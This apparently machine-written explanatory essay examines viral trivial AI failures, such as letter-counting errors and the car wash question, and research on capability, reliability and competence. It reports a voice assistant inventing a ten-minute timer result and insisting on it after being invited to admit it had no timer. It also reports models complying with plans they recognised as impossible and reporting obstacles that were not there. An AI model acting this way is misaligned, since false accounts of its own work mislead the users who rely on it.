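# What trivial failures of AI systems show about their capability and safety

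## The failures people share and the conclusions they draw

AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that nearly any adult could do. They miscount the letters in a word, or recommend walking to a car wash because it is close by. Such a wrong answer or action is a *trivial failure*, and people share these failures online both as jokes and as arguments. Some viewers conclude that the systems cannot think, some that nobody should trust them, and some that machines this stupid cannot be dangerous. These are separate claims, and a failure that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

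### The Husk videos

Many of the clips that spread in 2026 came from a 28-year-old American comedian who posts as Husk. CzechCrunch's *Baví miliony lidí tím, jak zesměšňuje AI*, a profile from November 2026, reports that he has about two million followers and that his most successful videos have up to 22 million views. A year or so earlier he had worked as a gardener. One evening he told ChatGPT's voice mode that a nuclear bomb had just gone off outside. The video had a hundred thousand views by morning, so he made more, telling it that a train had hit him and that he was stuck inside a whale. Later he asked it to do small tasks, always with a straight face.

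Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* describes a clip in which Husk asks the voice mode to time his mile run, tells it to stop a few seconds later, and gets a time of more than ten minutes. When he objects, it promises that this is the real time. He tells it that it can admit it if it can't do this, but it assures him again. When he asks whether it was ten minutes, it answers "Yup!" In April 2026 Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, played the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He called it a "known issue", explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and guessed that a fix would take "maybe another year".

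OpenAI replaced the voice model sooner than that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), published on 8 July, announced a model that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI promised "a better sense of time", but in context this meant knowing when to talk and when to wait, not measuring elapsed time. A day later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that Husk first tested the model by asking how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". It answered two, but the correct answer is four. Another user asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", an older question that most models by then got right, and the new voice model got that wrong as well. An OpenAI engineer reposted the "seventeen" video with a one-word expletive.

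On 13 September Husk posted another attempt at "seventeen" with ChatGPT. In reactions collected in The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT’s struggle to spell ‘Seventeen’*, viewers quote a count of Es that stays at three. An AI video tutor also counted three that autumn. Upworthy's *Comedian Husk asks his AI tutor how many ‘E’s are in ‘seventeen.’* gives the dialogue but does not name the product. The tutor first spells the word "S-E-V-E-E-N", which does have three Es, then spells it correctly and gives three again.

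Little had visibly changed by December 2026, with some months of Altman's year remaining. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, reported a round of improvements on 23 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-Live-1.1 on 15 October. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) lists better handling of accents, switches between languages, and dictation that mixes letters with numbers. Xataka's *ChatGPT ya tenía algunas de las voces más naturales de la IA* describes a set of adjustments rather than an overhaul. Neither article mentions timers or counting letters. According to CzechCrunch, Husk says that OpenAI at some point offered him early access to a fix in return for his account details, and that he declined. The Poke's *This video of an AI singing instructor* (2026) shows him taking lessons from an AI singing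 instructor in November.

### Why the answers go wrong, and why they vary

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, chunks that are often several letters long, and converts each token into a number. The model receives only these numbers, not the letters. "Strawberry" may be one token or two or three, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two Rs. A model can still learn spelling indirectly, because its training text includes words that people have spelled out. It tends to do better if it first writes the letters one by one, since each letter then becomes a separate token, but a quick answer skips that step. A voice model that takes in sound directly has, if anything, less access to the letters, because the sound of "seventeen" contains no Es to count.

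In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, an essay on why people enjoy stupid AI answers, Sarkar (2025) calls the token explanation an example of the "mechanismal defence". According to this defence, if a model doesn't process individual letters, its failure to count them is no more surprising than a chatbot's inability to fry an egg. Sarkar replies that the answer is still wrong and that the defence implicitly shifts the blame to the user, who asked a clear question. This seems right, because tokens explain why a system fails at this task and not at one that looks harder, but not whether the failure matters.

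The answers also vary by chance. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the product usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer in one conversation and a wrong one in the next. If a model counts the Es correctly nine times in ten, someone who asks in ten fresh conversations has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one mistake, and one is enough for a video. Within a conversation, however, each new token depends on the text so far. Once "three" is in the transcript, it is more likely to appear again, which may be part of why Husk's corrections so often fail.

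### One brand name, several models

The timer clip used OpenAI's voice mode, which ran on a much older and weaker model than the company's best. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed this out in April, noting that voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. He thought this was not obvious to many people, who would expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to. He was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, who had observed that voice mode fumbles the dumbest questions while Codex, the company's top paid coding product, works alone for an hour and restructures an entire code base. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's view that people who judge AI by the free version and people who use the strongest models for professional work are talking past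 each other.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the old voice mode scored 45.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the new GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2 per cent at its highest setting. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the scores were 0.7 and 75.2 per cent. Most of that gain comes from GPT-Live-1 handing harder questions to GPT-5.5, a much stronger text model, while it keeps the conversation going. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), OpenAI executives conceded that the lack of such a link had been a limitation.

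In the new product, paying users can choose a *reasoning mode*, in which the model behind the voice writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Free users get a smaller voice model that can call only on the fast version of GPT-5.5. The voice model also controls which questions are delegated, and it may handle a question about the letters in "seventeen" itself because the question resembles small talk. If so, the July clip tested the voice model alone. Gizmodo does not report which setting Husk used or whether the voice model delegated the question.

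The old-model explanation fits the timer clip well but fits the July "seventeen" clip less well, because that clip showed a flagship voice product a day after its release. The explanation also doesn't reassure people who use the app's voice feature, since they can't tell which model is counting.

### Three conclusions from one clip

People who ask a chatbot how many Rs are in "strawberry" rarely want to know the answer. Sarkar argues that they ask to get an answer they can talk about, and that a correct one would be a disappointment. Audience figures support his argument. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know*, an item in a newsletter for chief executives, reports that Instagram accounts of Husk's size typically draw likes, comments and shares equal to less than one per cent of their followers, while his posts consistently pass ten per cent.

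Viewers often conclude that the system has no real ability. Sandlin (2026) watched Husk try to get three voice assistants to count to a hundred together, then ask for some simple Spanish and the spelling of "strawberry". In *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, she judged ChatGPT to be just as bad at simple tasks as at more complicated ones. Her evidence for the complicated tasks is earlier Husk videos, in which he asks for help during a police stop or from inside a whale, so the whole comparison rests on one comedian's videos of voice assistants. Axios quotes a commenter who starts to believe that AI will replace people until the next Husk video brings him back to reality. Axios itself says that the audience draws "the broadest possible conclusion from the narrowest possible failure". It has a business slant, since it tells its readers that this inference slows the adoption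 of AI in their companies, but the criticism is sound regardless. The voice model could not run a timer because nobody had given it one, and that is very little evidence about whether OpenAI's other models can write software.

Landymore draws a different and better supported conclusion from the same clip. The missing timer bothers him less than the model's report of a ten-minute run that never happened and its friendly assurances after each objection. He asks why the model doesn't decline the request if it lacks the tool. The narrowness of the failure weakens this argument less, because users who depend on a system need to know when it cannot do something. In this case, the system gave a false report and stuck to it through repeated challenges, even when openly invited to admit the problem. The clip doesn't show how often this happens, but Altman's "known issue" comment suggests that it was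 not an isolated case.

The conclusion about danger usually comes as a joke. The Poke ran the September video under a headline saying it "suggests the AI apocalypse might take a while", and offered it as a glimmer of hope after recent reports that AI might wipe out humankind. Husk's caption called the miscount AI's "thermal exhaust port", after the small opening through which the heroes of *Star Wars* destroy a giant battle station. Other commenters joked that the machines would come for Husk first. Taken seriously, the inference that such failures make AI less dangerous assumes that a system that cannot count letters also lacks the skills it would need to do harm. Karpathy's comparison casts doubt on that assumption, because his list of what Codex can do includes finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems, as well as restructuring code. Sarkar worries that when researchers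 use stupid answers as rhetorical props, the laughter can draw attention away from genuine risks and failures.

### Capability, reliability, robustness and jaggedness

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "smart" or "stupid", for several properties.

*Capability* is what a system can do under suitable conditions when someone gives it the task. Those conditions include *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and settings that bring out the system's best performance. For example, a voice model that cannot time a run because it has no timer might be able to if it were given one.

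*Reliability* is how often a system succeeds on the tasks people actually give it, including on repeated attempts at the same task. A system that solves a hard problem in six attempts out of ten has the capability to solve it, but most people would not want to depend on it.

*Robustness* is how well a system's performance holds up when inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. Husk chooses such inputs in a mild way. He interrupts, contradicts and plays dumb, and Sandlin noticed that the answers get worse the longer Husk talks. But his opening questions are ordinary, so a wrong first count of the Es in "seventeen" is a failure of reliability. Only the answers that follow his prodding are evidence about robustness.

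*Jaggedness* is a profile of abilities in which a system fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things people find hard. Karpathy, as reported by The Decoder, attributes it partly to training. Reinforcement learning, in which an automatic signal rewards a model's good attempts, works best where a computer can check the result, as it can with code or arithmetic but not with everyday advice. He adds a commercial reason, which Willison quotes: business customers pay more for technical skills, so companies assign most of their people to those skills. His contrast between voice mode and Codex is weak evidence of jaggedness, however, because it compares two different models. In the strict sense, a jagged profile belongs to a single system, such as one that can restructure a code base but miscounts letters.

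Serious commentators draw roughly four conclusions from trivial failures. Some think such a failure reveals that the system lacks an ability, a gap that its successes elsewhere had hidden. Others think the failure says little about ability, because it may result from the way the model processes text, a weak version of the product or chance variation in its output. Critics concerned with deployment argue that, whatever the systems' abilities, if simple tricks can throw them off, they are neither reliable nor secure enough for the work people give them. And some researchers maintain that a system can fail silly tests and still be dangerous, because the tests may not measure the skills that could do harm.

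## The view that a trivial failure exposes a missing ability

Some critics take a trivial failure as proof that an AI system lacks an ability. They argue that anyone who understands a subject can handle its simplest case, so a system that fails the simplest case does not understand the subject. On this view, its successes on hard cases must have come from something else, such as a resemblance between the problem and its training text. A teacher would reason similarly about a student who solved differential equations but could not add seven and five, and would suspect that the student had copied the solutions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Melanie Mitchell have pressed versions of this argument.

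The argument therefore also reinterprets the model's successes. This works for students, because people learn addition first and rely on it in almost everything that follows. A language model doesn't learn in that order, so it might acquire a hard skill without the easy one. The critics need evidence that a model's hard successes don't rely on the simple skill, and research on multiplication provides some. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that models can often find the first digit of a large product but fail to find the last. The last digit is easier for a person because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the first depends on the whole calculation. A model with the opposite pattern is probably not using the method that schools teach. That is better evidence than a single wrong sum, although using a different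 method doesn't mean the model lacks understanding.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the critics' suspicion by measuring how often models fail to use concepts they can define. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts, asking each model to define a concept and then to answer questions that required using it. The "potemkin rate" is the percentage of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. The researchers found high rates for every model in every domain they tested. In their examples, GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it.

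The study examines the assumption behind exams that a student who answers a few questions correctly could answer the rest. Examiners assume this because people who can define a concept well can usually apply it. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. They also tried stricter keystones, which required a definition plus several correct classifications, and measured how well the models then did on ten further questions. This replaces a vague dispute about understanding with the question of how many correct answers are needed to predict the next one.

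The results are a good reason not to treat a fluent definition as evidence that a model can use the concept, but they don't show that the models understood nothing. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets about half of them wrong, so a potemkin rate means little unless it is compared with chance. Students also recite definitions they can't apply, and the keystone argument works only to the extent that students do this less often than models.

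*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had already offered an explanation for such errors. It argues that to understand a language model, one should look at the problem it was trained to solve, which consists of the task of predicting the next word, the training texts, and the network's architecture. The "embers" are traces of this training that remain visible when people use the model for something else. On this account, one would expect errors where the right answer is an unlikely continuation of the text.

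This explanation fits the critics' argument, but the researchers write that criticizing language models is not their goal, and that their perspective makes the models more impressive in some respects. They find it remarkable that a system for predicting words can decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, even if it makes mistakes. A person can accept that training explains the failures and still think the successes are real.

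### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question he had put to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. It described a person who wants to wash their car, then asked: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, but the answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post collected 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

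The question supports the critics' view better than letter counting does. Tokenization hides nothing relevant, and a model needs no tool to answer. It only has to know a fact that everyone knows and notice that it matters. The "embers" account may also explain why a model would miss this. Most text that compares walking with driving over a short distance probably favours walking, and very little of it concerns trips where the car itself has to get there.

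Four days after the post, Felix Wunderlich tested 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway. According to his *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the models had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question), had to choose between the two answers, and had to fill in a field for their reasoning. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, which he posted on Hacker News as felix089, he reported that 42 models chose walking in a single run. AI-Radar, a news site whose summary contains some errors, breaks down the 11 successes by company: three of eight Google models, two of four from xAI, two of three from Perplexity, one of nine from Anthropic, and one of twelve from OpenAI. The other two were the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

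Wunderlich then ran every model ten times. Only five were right every time, and GPT-5, which had passed the single run, was right seven times. daily.dev, which summarises articles for programmers, lists the five as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's success is surprising because it was a small, cheap and fairly old model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed. It may have understood something that they did not, or it may just have tended to answer "drive", and we can't tell which from a single question.

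### Moving the car wash

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a test that can. They began with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This let them compute the exact probability that each model gave to "walk" and to "drive", so chance variation in the output could not affect the result. Their score is the difference of the two logarithms:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

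A positive score means the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores on all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, which makes walking about nine times as probable as driving, to 13.8, which makes it almost a million times as probable.

Next they varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a sensible reason to walk or drive. If a model takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, distance should make no difference and it should always favour driving. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for coffee (the correlations between the two trips ran from 0.80 to 0.97). Changing the goal from coffee to a car wash shifted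 the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount at every distance. In the six failing models, that shift was too small at short distances, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving on all six phrasings, but its curve sloped like the others'. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a modest push toward driving made it answer "drive" at every distance. A screenshot of its answer would misleadingly have made it look like the only model that understood the question.

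In a further test, the researchers replaced either the distance or the goal with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a phrase that implied the opposite. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction. For the six failing models, changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal when the replacement phrases implied the opposite, but only 1.2 to 19 times as much when they were vague. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the replacement, Li and colleagues treat this result as qualitative and rest their conclusions on the curves.

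This is much stronger evidence than a screenshot, which shows one answer that somebody chose to post. The researchers used fixed phrasings, included a comparison case, and tested a prediction that could have failed. They also repeated the experiment with a petrol station and a tyre shop. Across the three scenarios, the six failing models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

To obtain the probabilities, the researchers added the word "Final:" after the question and scored the next word, so the models had to answer immediately. The curves therefore don't show what the same models would have answered after writing out their reasoning.

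### Removing the reason to drive

The same researchers then tested commercial models using ordinary text answers. Their first benchmark covers several kinds of unstated requirement, such as a shop being open or a sofa being light enough to carry. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 84 per cent on questions where such a requirement applied, but only 61.5 per cent on the car wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 60 per cent on that type. Models that handle most unstated requirements well do not lack common sense altogether, so any missing ability is narrower than the viral posts implied.

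Accuracy on these questions can still mislead, because a model that always picks the more cautious option will score well. The researchers' solution was to write questions in pairs. In one pair, the user has to move a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. Changing that word removes the obstacle and reverses the sensible answer. A model that has taken the obstacle into account should change its answer too. They call the size of this change selectivity:

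S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding action (driving, for example) when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it does so after the edit removes the requirement. A model that always answers "drive" gets a perfect p(A) but a selectivity of zero. The researchers tested ten models on 100 such pairs, asking each question seven times. The table shows results for four of the models and the human raters, with selectivity computed from unrounded figures.

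| | Requirement applies, p(A) | Requirement removed, p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18 per cent of trials it acted on one that wasn't there. All ten models made the second error more often than the first. This supports the critics, because it means some right answers are no better founded than the wrong ones. But the best models come close to the human raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly exceeds them. The human figure is inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose the pairs in the test. Even so, these results contradict the general claim that language models cannot take unstated requirements into account.

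The models do still fail in the original way. On questions where an object has to be at the destination, they chose correctly in 73 per cent of trials when the requirement applied, against 92 per cent or more on every other type of question. When the researchers asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models on average chose driving only 46 per cent of the time. The researchers collected these answers in July 2026, five months after the car wash question went viral.

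### Questions that invite calculation

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, treat the failure as an example of what they call salience bias, a tendency to work on the conspicuous details of a question, especially numbers, and overlook a condition that makes the plan impossible. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions that resemble ordinary planning problems. One type involves a calculation about carrying water in a slotted spoon, another about fuelling an electric car at a petrol station. A correct answer points out the problem and gives no plan.

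The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5 per cent, and eight models stayed below 30 per cent. The models did worse on questions with more irrelevant numbers. The researchers say the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often people will meet such failures in everyday use. They had a strong model attempt each draft question, kept the ones it failed, and rewrote the ones it solved to hide the trap better.

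Models often noticed the problem and produced the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86 per cent of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes cases in which the model recognised the trap and properly refused. GLM-5.1 knowingly complied on 44 per cent of all questions and avoided the trap on 27 per cent, so including those refusals lowers the share to 62 per cent at most, which is still high.

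The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took cases in which four of the models had noticed the trap but complied anyway, and asked again in other ways. When they revealed the trap or asked about the fact without the surrounding story, each model gave a proper answer in over 90 per cent of these cases. That result is less surprising given that they had selected cases in which the model had already shown that it knew. They did not repeat the exercise for answers that gave no sign of noticing, which best support the critics, so the experiment does not show whether the models had the knowledge in those cases.

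### The same question under different instructions

Two small studies by Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, make the most direct case against the view that the failure exposes a missing ability. In the earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 20 attempts without special instructions. Jo then added instructions from job-interview training to state the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, and the model passed 17 of 20 times. Its statement of the task was mainly about the car in the 17 successes and about the person in the three failures. When Jo instead told the model that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it passed only 6 times, so missing facts were not the main problem.

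The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode off. When the same recipe was part of an interview-coaching product's 60-line prompt, the model answered the question correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. When the recipe made up most of a 10-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and in all 100 attempts of a second run.

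Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before the recipe can shape it. In one informal trial, the model first recommended walking, then went through the recipe, noted that the car had to get there, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing only the suspect instruction. The long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, which could have affected the answers in other ways.

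Someone who doubts the critics can point out that the model and the question stayed the same while the score went from zero to perfect. The 10-line prompt doesn't mention cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge during the 20 failures. They were therefore failures of performance rather than competence. In the earlier study, the model usually corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked.

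A critic can answer that the question tests whether a system notices the point unprompted. The recipe includes an instruction to work out what needs to be accomplished, a step that people take without being told. Most users will not supply the recipe, and the product in Jo's study shows that developers who supply it can cancel its effect with other instructions. Knowing that a car must be at the car wash is of little use if the system doesn't use that knowledge when it gives advice.

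Both replies seem correct, and they narrow the disagreement. Jo's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the model doesn't know how car washes work, but they are compatible with the claim that it doesn't reliably check what a plan is for.

It's also unclear how far the improvement extends. Jo tested one question and never asked a version where walking is right, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so the prompt could have made the model favour driving in general. All hundred answers in the second run did mention that the car had to be there, which is evidence against this. Li and colleagues checked prompts on paired questions. They tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked for the goal to be broken into steps, much like Jo's recipe. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and it did so by 0.04. A further prompt, which told models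 to imagine that the key resource was absent, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began to report obstacles where there were none. SaliTrap reports that warnings about impossible premises raise scores a great deal, but every question in the benchmark has an impossible premise, so it has no comparable check.

The critics have more difficulty explaining the effect of reasoning modes. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Results from the first benchmark by Li and colleagues partly support this. On the car wash type of question, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91 per cent and Kimi K2.5 88 per cent, but DeepSeek R1, which also reasons before it answers, got only 58 per cent. Extra reasoning steps often help, but they don't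 guarantee that the model considers the right thing.

Later correct answers to the original question prove little. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says that people can no longer reproduce the failure because the example is on Reddit and models have learned it. This is an overstatement, since Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of 50 models, recorded 36 of 49 votes for walking, the wrong answer. But contamination does occur. In another Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose the car and cited an article about the car wash test to explain why models get it wrong. The tyre question is more informative because models have had less chance to read the answer.

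### Failures of the method and failures of the task

The importance of a missing ability depends on what causes the failure. Song and colleagues separate fundamental failures, which come from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks, from limitations in particular domains. Their third category is robustness failures, in which a harmless change, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, alters the answer. Better data or a suitable tool may fix a failure in one domain, but a fundamental failure could persist through many such repairs. The critics need a fundamental failure to support conclusions about everything else a model does.

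The survey's clearest example is the "reversal curse". A model that has learned from its training text that A is B often cannot answer questions that require knowing B is A. Researchers trace this to training that runs only from earlier words to later ones. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, does not have the problem. The reversal curse looks like a real gap in what models trained in one direction learn from a sentence, since a person who understood the sentence would not have it.

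Song and colleagues also classify counting as a fundamental failure, and note that it persists in reasoning models. They attribute it to the way text is split into tokens, to how models represent a word's position, and to training data. A failure can thus be built into the method and still be very weak evidence of a lack of understanding, just as a colour-blind person's mistakes with traffic lights are weak evidence that they don't understand traffic rules. For the critics' argument to work, the failure must be both fundamental and located in the reasoning itself.

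The car wash question comes closer to meeting that standard. The survey lists physical common sense among the fundamental failures because models have read about objects but never handled them. Jo's experiments point to another failure on the list, compositional reasoning, in which a model has each piece of knowledge it needs but fails to combine them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and it could judge that 100 metres is a short walk, but without help it did not give the first fact priority over the second.

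## The view that a trivial failure says little about ability

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still give the wrong answer. A wrong answer can have many causes besides a missing ability, so they consider a failure weak evidence about ability until someone has ruled out those other causes. Teachers reason the same way about a student who knows the material but freezes in an exam.

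### Competence and performance

This argument relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between *competence*, the knowledge a speaker has of a language, and *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with everyday mistakes. A native English speaker may blurt out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb, or fail to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory is limited. But an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge.

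Psychologists who study infants and animals use the distinction to design experiments. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore had infants watch puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

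Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up near English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. To remove that obstacle, researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This was much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than his failure to speak would have been.

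Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines. His examples of odd machine failures include systems that solved college-level mathematics problems but could not add seven ones. He argues that such a failure shows a deep difference only if the comparison is "species-fair", meaning it allows for the different constraints on people and machines. He doesn't expect every difference to disappear. His article, which deals mostly with image recognition, ends with a problem that some machines still fail even when the comparison is fair.

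The distinction can also be used against machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how sceptics in linguistics have used it to dismiss language models, on the ground that the models capture patterns of usage but not the knowledge underlying them. Millière considers this dismissal premature.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost entirely in one direction: they ask whether a model that succeeds memorised the answer or used a shortcut, but tend to assume that a model that fails lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human qualities too easily, but they don't think one bias should be corrected with another. They give examples rather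 than a survey of the field, so it's hard to tell how common the habit is. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related complaint that critics judge machines against an inflated picture of what people can do.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without the word "knowledge", because it may be the wrong word for a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

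### Three kinds of interference

Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can make a competent model fail. One is an *auxiliary task demand*, something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, researchers can test a model's sensitivity to English grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking. Answering the question requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from using grammar correctly.

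Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the original study had used.

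Another kind of interference is a limit on computation. A model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of processing first, and theoretical work shows that this isn't enough for many problems that require a sequence of steps. The reasoning modes of commercial products help because writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more processing. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. Huginn had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. The researchers selected this single sentence, but Huginn's average scores on reasoning tests also rose with more repetitions.

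The remaining kind is *mechanistic interference*, in which a model has learned a sound method but another process inside it disrupts that method. Researchers have observed this in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorises the sums in its training data and later develops a general method. For a while the memorised answers interfere, so the network gets new sums wrong even though it has already learned the general method. It does well on new sums only after further training has removed the memorised answers.

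That is good evidence for those networks, because the researchers could look inside them and identify the method. Extending it to commercial chatbots is more speculative. The car wash failure could be interference, with a habit of recommending walking for short trips overriding knowledge about cars. The experiments that varied the distance are consistent with this, but they measured only the models' answers, so they can't show that two separate mechanisms were competing.

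Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They say competence depends on whether the method is general. A system with an unfamiliar but general procedure for addition can add, whereas one that looks up sums in a huge table cannot, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table.

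### What a model would do if it tried

"Ideal conditions" is a vague standard. A more precise account comes from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. Roughly, they say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their fuller definition is that a model M can do X if and only if

there is some set of background conditions in which, across many instances of X, M succeeds whenever its output is best explained as being directed at X.

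Background conditions include the prompt, the way software splits text into tokens, and the method for choosing each word of the output. Elicitation means searching among these conditions. The definition implies that a fair comparison between two models may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that helps one may hinder the other.

On this view, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Finding one such set is enough to show that the model has the capability, but showing that it lacks the capability would require showing that it fails under every set. A model that fails with one prompt might still succeed with a better prompt, more time or a suitable tool.

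However, a right answer may come from something other than the capability, so the asymmetry is not between right and wrong answers. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might have memorised the vases' labels, be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn, or be guessing and getting lucky. Similarly, the language model GPT-4 did well on a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, but researchers found that it had memorised much of the set. BERT, an older model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on simple cues such as shared words. It did worse when those cues pointed to the wrong answer.

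The "trying" clause is meant to exclude such cases without assuming that the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when someone alters a relevant part of the question and stay the same when someone alters an irrelevant part. A model told to answer 57 to every question will give the correct sum for 23 + 34, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding. The paired questions about couches and lamps in the previous section work the same way, since changing one word reverses the sensible answer. Harding and Sharadin admit that the test cannot separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that researchers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings.

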